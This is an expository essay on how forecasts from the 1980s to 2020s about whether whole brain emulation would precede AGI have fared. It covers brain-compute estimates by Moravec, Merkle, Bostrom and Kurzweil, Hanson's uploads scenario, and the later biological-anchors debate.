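# How early expectations of brain emulation preceding artificial general intelligence fared

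## The question of which technology would come first

A whole brain emulation is a hypothetical computer model of a particular brain, built from a scan and detailed enough to reproduce that brain's internal processes and therefore its behavior. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most mental work, however it is built. From the late 1980s to the 2010s, a small group of people argued about which would arrive first. Most were transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the biological limits of human bodies and minds, or early researchers on the risks of AI. They originally called an emulation of a person an "upload", and the economist Robin Hanson later shortened "emulation" to "em". A working human emulation would arguably be an AGI too, so the question was whether the first AGI would be a copy of a person or a new kind of mind.

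An upload would start out with a person's memories, habits and attachments, while a designed AI would have only what its builders had managed to put there. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, thought uploads were unusually easy to reason about for such a distant technology, and used fairly ordinary economics to analyse wages, loans and population growth in a world with uploads. People who worried about AI cared more about safety. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, pointed out that builders of a designed AI would have to specify values such as fairness in terms a machine could use, while an emulation of a decent person would already have them. Psychologists could also screen an emulation for antisocial tendencies. Eth granted that emulations would probably build designed AI later, and that this step would be the more dangerous one.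 The hope was that fast-thinking emulations would handle it better than biological people could.

The hope that emulation would come first was common. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reported an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, in which the vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer transition to AGI. The poll was about which order would be better, not which was more likely. As late as 2023, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, held a workshop on whether a coordinated effort could speed up emulation enough for it to come before AGI.

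### What it takes to copy a brain

Most later writers start from the roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which splits emulation into scanning brain tissue, translating the scan into a model, and running the model.

To scan a brain, technicians would have to preserve it chemically after death, probably stain it, and cut it into pieces thin enough for a microscope, while keeping track of how the fibres connect across each cut. The thinnest axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's output) are around 50 nanometres across or less, so the images have to resolve details of about 5 nanometres throughout the brain. The images also have to capture whatever determines how each part works. Electron microscopes show the shapes of synapses, the junctions between neurons, but reveal much less of their chemistry.

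Translation is done mostly by software, which corrects distortions and noise, traces every fibre through the stack of images, finds the synapses, sorts the cells into types, and estimates how strongly each connection acts. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Somebody still has to supply the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, including the rules of plasticity, the changes in connections by which a brain learns and remembers. The gap between a connectome and an emulation can be wide. Biologists published the wiring of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, and nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation of the worm.

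Running the model requires memory to hold the state of every part, processors to update that state, and enough bandwidth between the processors. It also requires a simulated or robotic body and surroundings to act in. Hanson expected an upload with no connection to the world to go crazy or attempt suicide.

How much of each resource the project needs depends on the level of emulation, meaning how much biological detail the model includes. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels, from large functional modules through simple spiking neurons, ion channels and proteins down to quantum interactions. A coarse model takes little computing power to run, but its builders need to understand a great deal about what brain regions compute. Builders of a very fine model need to understand little beyond basic physics and chemistry, but they need an enormous amount of data and computing power.

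The plan for brain emulation assumes that at some level between atoms and whole brain regions, finer detail stops mattering to what happens above it. Sandberg and Bostrom called this property scale separation. Computers have it, which is why a program can emulate an old machine by reproducing its bits and ignoring its electrical currents. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that emulation would be infeasible if brains, like turbulent fluids, lacked it.

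The list of steps has changed slightly since 2008, when it was an open question whether researchers could work out what a neuron does from its scanned structure alone. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, described the required capabilities as recording brain activity, reconstructing the wiring, and modelling the brain from both. The newer plan also requires researchers to measure living brains, which is a large extra demand.

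### Emulation and imitation

A program can act like a person without being a model of anyone's brain, and much of the confusion in this subject comes from running the two together. Sandberg and Bostrom gave a definition that separates them. Suppose a system has an internal state x, which changes under inputs I by a rule f, and produces outputs O through a readout g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

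A second system, with state X, rule F and readout G, simulates the first if it starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs, all within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so producing the right outputs through a clever readout is not enough.

A brain model cannot be expected to reproduce the original brain's behavior exactly, because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, and two runs from almost identical states will drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore required only that the emulation stay within the range of what the original brain might have done if it had been subject to the same noise.

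Max Schons, who led a recent survey of the field, told the Allen Institute that large language models are in a sense brain simulators, since they replicate some human behaviour, but that they do not process information the way a brain does. The survey's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), compares AI to glass crystal that sparkles like a diamond, and emulation to a diamond grown in a laboratory. This comparison slightly undersells AI. For most of the economic and safety questions that made people care which technology came first, a machine that does a person's work matters a great deal whether or not it works like a brain.

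### Three expected orders

Those who expected emulation first mostly reasoned from the difficulty of AI. Hanson compared uploading to porting software to a new computer. A programmer who knows the language a program is written in can port it without understanding the program itself, whereas designing an AI is like writing the program from scratch. Copying intelligence may therefore be possible even if nobody can work out how it functions. Sandberg and Bostrom added that emulation had a well-defined goal and looked reachable by extending existing technology, while there was no clear way to measure how far AI was from success.

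Others expected designed AI first, and many of them had self-improving AI in mind. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work would design still better machines. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and the runaway growth in ability that people expect from it is called an intelligence explosion. Good's argument is about what happens after human-level AI, but the related idea of a "seed AI" affects which technology might come first. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes a seed AI as a modest AI that bootstraps itself into an impressive one. If that can happen, programmers need to build only the modest AI, and AI could overtake emulation with little warning.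 Eth argued more simply that designed AI has fewer requirements. It needs only hardware and AI research, while emulation needs hardware, detailed neuroscience and, probably, tiny probes that nobody had built.

A third group expected emulation research to lead first to brain-inspired (or neuromorphic) AI, which borrows principles learned from brains without copying any individual brain. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that efforts at emulation would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produced even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind. Safety-minded people liked this order least. Such an AI would be as messy inside as a brain, and so hard to align with any chosen values, and it would lack the human values that a faithful copy would have. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on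 the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that solving everything about emulation would be great, but solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of it would be quite bad.

Whether emulation or brain-inspired AI would come first depends mainly on how much understanding a copy requires. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis was that builders would need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules for updating them, but not an understanding of how the parts give rise to intelligence. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, another Forum post, argues instead that anyone trying to emulate a brain would necessarily come to understand its learning algorithms, and that somebody would then use them to build an AI before the emulation was ready. Sandberg and Bostrom had conceded that emulation needs some functional understanding, if only to know which data to collect and whether a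 test has succeeded.

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* also disputed the by-product argument, doubting that having emulated neurons would bring anyone much closer to a brain-like AI, any more than having transistors had brought people close to ordinary AI. The reply was that evolution has already shaped neurons into good components for intelligence, and that brains offer a working example of how to put them together. That seems right, but it leaves open how much engineers could learn from that example before they finished an emulation.

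### The people who argued about it

The Extropians were a transhumanist circle of the 1990s with a busy mailing list and a magazine, *Extropy*, which first published Hanson's essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000 to build a self-improving AI, but the institute soon turned to the problem of making one safe. It also ran a conference, the Singularity Summit. Foresight Institute's *More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* describes Juergen Schmidhuber, Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel as speaking for designed AI at one of these meetings, and Anders Sandberg, David Chalmers and Ray Kurzweil for emulation.

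Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In 2007 the institute held the workshop that led to the emulation roadmap. Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, where they and colleagues argued in 2008 over emulation and self-improving AI. LessWrong grew out of the blog in 2009 and became the main forum for these questions.

Chalmers remarked in 2010 that most of the discussion had taken place outside universities. The participants also knew each other. Hanson, an economics professor who blogged at Overcoming Bias, was a research associate of Bostrom's institute and had attended the Oxford workshop. Agreement between two of these groups was therefore weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would have been.

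### How to score the forecasts

The forecasts come in different kinds, and a verdict on one kind does not carry over to another.

Chalmers cites Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction of a singularity by 2021, which Yudkowsky had already disowned by 2010. The prediction failed, but its failure has no bearing on whether AI would arrive before emulation. A date forecast can also be right for the wrong reason. Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by about 2030 relied on estimates of when engineers could emulate a whole brain. If human-level AI arrives by then along some other route, Kurzweil will have been right about the date but not the route.

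Hanson's essay contains both an order forecast, a prediction of which technology will come first, and a conditional forecast, a prediction of what would follow from a premise that is not itself asserted. Most of the essay describes what would happen if uploads came before human-level AI, and that part will go untested if they do not. But Hanson also called the scenario "rather likely", and that forecast can count against him if human-level AI comes first.

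Even while people dispute whether AGI has arrived, the order can be judged by comparing how near each technology is. Nobody claims that a human emulation exists. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, researchers have yet to record the full brain of any organism at single-cell resolution, and the Allen Institute puts human emulation a few decades away. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, forecasts AGI within 20 years, probably within 5 to 10, and emulation only later. Someone who thinks AGI is already here and someone who thinks it is ten years off can therefore agree that it comes before emulation. These estimates could change; the post allows that funding on the scale that AI now receives would bring emulation meaningfully closer. AGI would still count as first if it then helped to build an emulation a year or two later.

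Which technology comes first also depends on what counts as an emulation. Most existing brain models hold their connection strengths fixed, so they cannot learn, and none copies a particular human. A generic human brain model that could learn and do a job would not copy a particular person either, but it would bear out most of Hanson's economic reasoning, and the emulation-first forecasters would deserve some credit for it.

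The by-product forecast needs a stricter test than the other two because it concerns causes as well as order. It was right only if the AI that arrived drew on what researchers learned by scanning, recording and modelling real brains. A loose resemblance to the brain is not enough, because artificial neural networks developed from simplified models of neurons that are decades older than any emulation project.

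## Forecasts from computing power, 1988 to 2005, and how their dates fared

Many of the early dates for human-level machines came from the same short calculation. A forecaster estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to match the brain, then worked out when computers would be that fast by assuming Moore's law would continue. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years. Forecasters usually restated this as a doubling, every one to two years, of computer speed or of the amount of computing a dollar buys.

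If the best computer performs C operations per second, the brain's work needs B, and speed doubles every d years, then the wait in years is

d × log₂(B / C)

Because the date depends on the logarithm of the brain's computing power, a large error in estimating that power shifts the date only modestly. Underestimating it by a factor of ten makes the date 3.3 doublings too early, or five years if a doubling takes 18 months. But the formula only predicts when a computer will be fast enough. To predict an upload or an AI, a forecaster also had to make assumptions about software, and most of the problems came from those assumptions.

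### How much computing a brain does

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, because it was one of the few pieces of nervous tissue whose job programmers already knew how to do. In *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he counted about a million fibres leaving the retina, each signalling some feature of the image about ten times a second. A vision program needed at least 100 instructions to compute each signal, so the retina did the work of about a billion (10^9) instructions per second. Scaling up to the whole brain would multiply that by about 1,000 if done by neuron count, or by 100,000 if done by volume. Moravec chose a compromise factor of 10,000 and got 10^13 instructions per second for the whole brain.

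Nine years later, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, scaled by volume alone, which raised the figure to 10^14 instructions per second. He checked this estimate against IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Deep Blue did the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second when playing chess, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but this is weak support because nobody had measured that fraction.

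Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox, estimated the brain's computing power in three ways in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989). The first multiplied 10^15 synapses by about ten impulses a second, which gives 10^16 operations per second. The second, a retina calculation like Moravec's, gave 10^12 to 10^14. The third was based on energy. Sending a nerve impulse one millimetre takes about 5 × 10^-15 joules, and the brain has perhaps 10 watts available for computing, so it can perform at most 2 × 10^15 such steps per second. Merkle settled on a range of 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second.

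The synapse and retina methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Counting synaptic events roughly indicates the computing power needed to imitate the brain's parts, while the retina method estimates what an efficient program needs to do the brain's job. Anders Sandberg raised this in the peer commentary on Moravec's paper (1998), where he counted signals between columns of cortical cells and got 10^16. Moravec replied that only the final computation mattered, "not the fuss in doing it". But someone who wants to copy a particular brain also has to consider how it does the computation. Moravec's figure allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate an actual neuron. He assumed that programs would reproduce the combined function of groups of a thousand neurons.

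### Moravec's changing dates

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recounted his own forecasts. In the early 1970s he put the requirement at about 10^12 operations per second, a million times what AI researchers then had. John McCarthy, his advisor and one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. Moravec thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could wire together a million cheap processors in about ten years. In his essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, from the later 1970s, he concluded that engineers could close the gap in ten years and achieve human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

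No Apollo programme for AI came, and by the end of the 1970s Moravec was hoping for an effort like those at weapons laboratories, which would have taken about 20 years. By the mid-1980s he had given up on special funding and was asking when an ordinary researcher could afford the machine. He estimated that a $10,000 computer would perform 10^13 operations per second by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the requirement tenfold, but computing had become cheaper faster than he expected, so he kept a date of about 2030, now for a $1,000 machine.

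The estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold between the first forecast and the last. At 18 months per doubling, that accounts for about ten years of delay, but the date moved by more than forty years. Most of the difference came from Moravec's changing view of who would pay for the computer, which Moore's law does not predict.

### Bostrom's calculation, worked through

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as a lower bound on the brain's computing power. He got an upper bound of about 10^17 by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The fastest computer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second.

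Reaching 10^14 from there takes a 67-fold increase, or 6.1 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, this takes a little over nine years (early 2007), and at 12 months it takes six (the very start of 2004). Reaching 10^17 takes 16 doublings, or 24 years at the slower rate (the end of 2021) and 16 years at the faster one (the end of 2013). Bostrom gave 2004 to 2008 for the lower bound and 2015 to 2024 for the upper. His later dates fall one to two years after the calculated ones, and he did not explain why.

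These dates were about right. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second. The Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory passed 10^17 in 2018, well inside the second window. From December 1997 to 2018, the speed of the fastest supercomputer doubled about every 15 months on average, a rate between the two Bostrom had used. Growth was faster than this average until 2005 and slower afterwards.

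Moravec's hardware dates also held up. *After Life* predicted 10^13 instructions per second in a supercomputer "in a little over twenty years" and in a personal computer in forty. The article's own trend, a thousandfold fall in cost every twenty years, implies about 27 years for the supercomputer. Japan's Earth Simulator was past 10^13 in 2002, and a $700 graphics card could reach it in 2017. Moravec's 1998 forecast was 10^14 instructions per second in a home computer before 2030. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999 (roughly $1,000 in 1998 money), performs about 10^14 floating-point operations per second. This comparison slightly favors Moravec, because graphics chips do simple arithmetic in parallel and he was counting general-purpose instructions.

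Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did the most to popularise these forecasts, was less accurate about cheap hardware. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected a personal computer to match it by about 2020. In 2026 no home computer comes close to that in ordinary arithmetic. Computing kept getting cheaper, but not at the accelerating rate he had projected.

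| Forecast | Operations per second | Date given | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1989), supercomputer | 10^13 | soon after 2009 | 2002 |
| Moravec (1989), personal computer | 10^13 | about 2029 | about 2017 |
| Bostrom, lower bound, supercomputer | 10^14 | 2004–2008 | 2005 |
| Moravec (1998), home computer | 10^14 | before 2030 | about 2025 |
| Bostrom, upper bound, supercomputer | 10^17 | 2015–2024 | 2018 |
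| Kurzweil (1999), personal computer | 2 × 10^16 | about 2020 | not by 2026 |

### What the forecasters expected of uploads

In the writings that give their forecast dates, none of these four forecasters expected someone to copy a brain first, even though they all measured progress in units of brains.

Moravec wrote some of the best-known descriptions of uploading, and in them superintelligent machines already exist. Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, wrote of the "annoying certainty" that such machines would outdo people at everything, and offered uploading as a way to keep up. In his procedure, a robot surgeon models a small clump of the patient's neurons, checks the model against the living tissue, lets the patient switch between the two, and then removes the clump and moves on to the next. In the *After Life* version, the surgeon works through the brain layer by layer,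 relying on "a comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture". Both the robot surgeon and that understanding would have to exist before anyone could be uploaded.

*After Life* also predicted that general-purpose robots would be practical by about 2000, that robots with a detailed internal simulation of the world would follow by about 2020, and that by about 2030 robot makers could buy ready-made reasoning abilities from the conventional AI industry. No general-purpose household robot was on sale in 2000. Moravec had listed bathroom cleaning as an early application, but software that could write and reason arrived before machines that could clean a bathroom.

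Merkle came closest to forecasting one of the steps in emulation. His *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989) was a costed plan for mapping every connection in a human brain. He treated the brain as 1.3 × 10^21 cubes, each 10 nanometres across, and proposed to cut it into about 70,000 slices and image them over three years with 1,000 electron microscopes. The microscopes would cost half a billion dollars. Analysing the images would have cost $340 billion with 1989 computers, but Merkle assumed that computing would get a hundred times cheaper every decade, which would reduce this to $34 million in twenty years. The whole project's cost would therefore fall below a billion dollars sometime between about 1999 and 2009.

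That forecast failed, apparently because tracing neurons still required too much human labour. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, and that paying people to correct the software's mistakes in tracing neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, less than a thousandth of the human number. Merkle budgeted nothing for human proofreading because he expected software to recognise neurons reliably and thought such software was close to the state of the art. He was right that computing would become cheap, but the tracing was not automated as soon as his forecast required. He also planned to scan in 10-nanometre cubes, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom later called for 5-nanometre detail, which would produce about eight times as much data.

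Merkle also said little in his plan about how neurons compute, which *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats as a problem largely separate from scanning. He thought the plan could help AI because studying natural brains "might well be faster than rediscovering the basic principles of intelligence from scratch", which makes him a forerunner of the people who expected brain-inspired AI. He did not present the plan as a way to upload anyone.

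Bostrom belongs in that group too. In his 1998 paper, he wrote that AI still needed both hardware and knowledge of the brain's learning rules and the wiring infants are born with. He made "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would have enough of this knowledge within about fifteen years, by 2012, and programmers could then use it "without necessarily modelling the brain in any biologically realistic way". He mentioned uploading only in the 2005 postscript, as an extreme version of the same approach that might need molecular nanotechnology.

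Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster associated with uploading, expected it roughly a decade after AGI. His date for human-level AI was 2029, and O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, quotes him as saying he had "consistently said 2029" for a functioning artificial brain. He expected researchers to work out the brain's main principles and build machines that used them. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, estimated that this would take about 10^16 calculations per second. Copying a specific person would take finer detail and about 10^19 calculations per second, and he expected it by about the end of the 2030s.

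Kurzweil's date of 2029 has been much more stable than the numbers behind it. In a recent talk quoted by the trade publication NAB Amplify, he recalled basing the 1999 forecast on a requirement of "about a trillion calculations per second", which is 20,000 times less than the figure in the book. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructed his more famous date of 2045 for the singularity. That is the year in which the computing produced would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. AI Impacts saw no reason for anything in particular to happen at that level, and suggested that the number might make sense only as an upper bound on when something disruptive should have happened.

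### Enough power to run a copy, or to build something else

Running a brain emulation requires a fast enough computer, and by the forecasters' estimates such computers have existed for years. If 10^17 operations per second is enough, computers were fast enough to run a human emulation in 2018. Bostrom's 2005 postscript added a higher figure, 2 × 10^19 operations per second, for a whole brain at the level of detail that the Blue Brain project planned to use. Large AI data centres exceeded that in low-precision arithmetic by 2024. Memory and bandwidth matter too, and the 2008 roadmap gave later dates for finer models. Still, a faster computer would not be enough to produce an emulation today, because nobody has a scan of a human brain to run or a validated set of rules for running one.

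The calculation therefore gave almost no information about when uploads would arrive. Better chips lowered the cost of storing and analysing images, as Merkle expected, but they did not preserve the tissue, stain it or measure how living synapses behave.

The other inference was that computers with as much power as a brain would make some kind of human-level AI possible. Moravec's examples of AI improving with faster hardware came from fields such as chess and speech recognition. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided those fields precisely because they seemed limited by computing speed. They worked instead on problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, and Hanson asked why progress on those should follow the hardware. Moravec answered that the unconscious part of human thinking needs both huge computing power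 and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", and that his robots would acquire the knowledge gradually. In the same exchange Wlodzislaw Duch, a physicist and neural-network researcher, objected that speed was only one necessary condition, and that Japan's Fifth Generation project had promised very fast machines for logical inference but achieved little.

Hanson's distinction was sound, but it mattered less than it seemed to at the time. Modern AI systems get most of their knowledge by training on enormous collections of text and other data, and training depends on computing power. Moravec anticipated part of this in 1998. He expected big computers "at the factory" to work through large training sets and produce settings that manufacturers would copy into many cheaper robots. Companies now do much the same when they train a model once and run copies of it for customers.

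Moravec did not follow the idea through to its economic conclusion, which is that a very expensive training run can be worth paying for if the result can be copied millions of times. In the same paper, he thought it unlikely that anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to develop "one ersatz-human", so he expected AI to wait until the hardware cost about $1,000. When a commenter, David Villa, asked why nobody would make the investment, Moravec replied that it would take hundreds of millions of dollars and that there was not enough "perceived need or plausibility". That was true in 1998. When companies later began to spend such sums, they got capable AI before the home computers Moravec had been waiting for were common.

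The forecasts also focused on the wrong quantity, the speed a machine needs to run a mind. The main computational demand in modern AI has been training, which is measured in total operations. Training Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. A computer performing 10^17 operations per second, Bostrom's upper bound, would take about 290 days to do that many. A machine can therefore match the brain's speed some years before anyone has done enough training on it, which helps explain why nothing dramatic happened in 2005 when Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate.

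Bostrom's guess about software was less accurate. He wrote that backpropagation, the standard way of training artificial neural networks, did not scale well beyond a few thousand neurons, and he hoped for learning rules closer to the brain's. The systems that succeeded use backpropagation in far larger networks. He was right that learning from data would beat entering facts by hand, but the 15 years of neuroscience he was waiting for turned out not to be what limited progress.

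So the hardware forecasts did much better as forecasts of AI than of uploads. This was because computing power happened to be the main input to the kind of AI that worked and was never the main obstacle to emulation, not because anyone had found the true speed of the brain. Moravec deserves more credit than the others because he argued explicitly that computing power was setting the pace of AI and gave evidence from several decades of robotics.

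### Studies of the forecasters' record

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, that two researchers had gathered for the Singularity Institute. Ninety-five of them gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range, and labelled each forecaster an expert or a non-expert.

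The dates were widely scattered, with gaps of fifty years common even among experts. Forecasters also tended to place AI a similar distance away regardless of when they made their predictions, with 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions putting it 16 to 25 years in the future. The data did not support the popular theory that forecasters choose dates just before their own deaths in the hope that AI will save them. Of 55 forecasts where Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it.

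The study's most quoted finding was that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, reported in 2016 that the comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The predicted dates still differ so widely that most of the forecasters must have been wrong, but this does not show that every method was equally bad. Fifteen failed predictions, most of them from before the late 1980s, are also a small sample against which to judge the rest.

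Armstrong and Sotala made a more useful criticism of arguments of the form "Moore's law hence AI", for which they cited Bostrom. They distinguished progress by "grind", which takes predictable amounts of money and labour, from progress that needs a new insight. A hardware trend can be used to predict when AI will arrive only if the remaining work is grind, and forecasters often did not show that it was. This criticism is a little harsh on Bostrom, whose paper has a long section on software, but he described his software estimate as a wild guess. In 2008 he added that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

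They thought emulation was one of the few proposals with a convincing case that it needed only hard work, not new insight. That may still be true, but knowing what work remains does not mean that anyone will pay for it, or that it will be finished before somebody has an insight into another approach.

Unusually, Kurzweil made enough dated predictions for others to score. He reviewed his own 1999 predictions for 2009 and judged 127 of 147 (86%) to be at least essentially correct. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used volunteer assessors instead, who accepted somewhat less than half of the predictions as true or weakly true. The paper called this record "surprisingly good" but Kurzweil's self-assessment very inaccurate. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the predictions for 2019, and the volunteers accepted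 only about a quarter. Many of these predictions concerned displays, telephones and computers in clothing, so they are only indirect evidence about his forecast for 2029. The results suggest that Kurzweil predicted the direction of change better than its timing, and that his timing was worse for later dates.

Kurzweil's forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 has done better. In this test, a judge holds text conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute conversations picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. This did not settle Kurzweil's own bet on the question, which requires much longer interviews, but his date no longer looks far-fetched.

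### The later argument over brain-based anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, revived the method in a draft report on "biological anchors". Cotra forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She improved the method mainly by estimating the computation needed to train a system as well as to run it.

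The simplest anchor was the computation a human brain performs while learning what an adult knows. If the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) and this learning takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, it requires about 10^24 operations. The highest anchor was based on evolution. Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all our ancestors had performed about 10^41 operations, which might be how many it takes to find intelligence by blind search. Cotra gave most of the weight to anchors in between, which assumed a neural network that did about as much computing as a brain and estimated from machine learning results how much data the network would need. After adding forecasts of cheaper chips, better algorithms and higher spending, Cotra arrived at a median date of around 2050.

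Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in a December 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that one tells us little about the other. As an analogy, he pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody thinks AGI should have arrived when engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts. He also argued that AGI requires less computation as its designers learn more, and that a new method could make the old estimate irrelevant. Yudkowsky would not name a year of his own but suspected that a forecast of 2050 was too late.

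Yudkowsky also appealed to the record of past forecasts, using Moravec as an example, but he treated Moravec unfairly. He took *Mind Children* to predict human-level AI in about 2010. Moravec had predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would have the necessary power by then, and that personal computers would have it only around 2030. His supercomputer forecast was right, and early if anything. Several readers objected to this misreading at the time, though Moravec's loose writing about "human equivalence" did invite it.

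Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were most useful as a soft upper bound. He said they could not identify the year AGI would arrive, but he would find it surprising if researchers could afford to train systems on such a scale and still had not built it. In 2022, Cotra moved the median earlier, to about 2040. Both conceded something to Yudkowsky, since a soft upper bound is a weaker claim than a median.

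Defenders now have a stronger answer, that the framework was sound but some of the inputs were too cautious. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the halving time for language models had been about eight months. With that figure and the actual growth in spending, the same model gives much earlier dates. A critic can reply that this was the original complaint, because if the date depends heavily on how fast people improve their algorithms, the brain contributes little to the forecast.

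The critic seems to be right on that point. PaLM's training passed the childhood anchor of 10^24 operations in 2022, and PaLM was plainly not an adult human mind, so the most literal version of the analogy failed. Estimates of computing power were still useful, though Yudkowsky's essay could leave a reader thinking they were nearly worthless. People who watched the growth of training computation had good reason to expect large improvements in AI during the 2020s. By then they could base that expectation on experiments with neural networks, without any comparison to the brain.

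### Shane Legg and 2028

The forecast of Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, is a good test of what this style of reasoning could produce. Legg has traced it to reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* soon after it came out. The book convinced him that computing power and data would both keep growing exponentially for decades, and he concluded that learning algorithms that could use this growth would become increasingly valuable. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. At the end of that year he wrote on his blog that his forecast was unchanged, and in 2023 he still gave a 50% chance by 2028.

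Nobody can score the forecast yet, because 2028 is more than a year away. It already looks far better than it did in 2011, when it was well outside respectable opinion. Some of this may be luck, since among 95 forecasts spread over more than a century, a few will land close to the right year whatever their reasoning, and people remember those. Legg has a better claim to credit than most, because the mechanism he described is close to what happened, and because he stated probabilities and left them unchanged for more than a decade. He thought neuroscience would help, but his forecast did not depend on anyone measuring the brain's speed precisely or copying a brain.

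## Robin Hanson's 1994 argument that uploads could come first

Moravec and Legg both expected capable AI to follow fairly soon once computers were powerful enough. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson considered the alternative, a period when computers matched the brain's power but nobody knew how to program one to think like a person. He argued that computers might run copies of people in the meantime.

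### The premises

Hanson first argued that AI, which he described as designing intelligent systems from scratch, would be difficult. Because the brain is extremely complex, he thought designing something equally capable might be among the hardest tasks anyone attempts. The only evidence he gave was his impression from nine years of AI research, and he noted that many AI researchers disagreed.

Hanson argued that if AI is that hard, computers will probably match the brain's power well before anyone can write human-level software for them. He acknowledged that software would improve too, since a programmer in 1994 could do much more with a thirty-year-old computer than its first users could. But the brain's software might still be too good to match by the time computers were powerful enough.

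Hanson argued that neuroscientists might be able to port a mind to a computer without understanding how the brain's parts produce a mind. They would need a scan of the whole brain, for which he cited Merkle's mapping plan, and a good enough model of how each small part, such as a synapse, cell or cluster of cells, changes in response to the others. He thought such models must exist because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and because small disturbances do not stop a brain from working. He admitted that the models might be hard to find.

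The essay also depends on the premise that human labour will stay very productive until there is human-level AI. Hanson argued that people's tools are worth much less without a human brain to use them. He concluded that uploads would earn a lot of money and that investors would pay to create them as soon as they could. He expected a sharp transition once that investment began.

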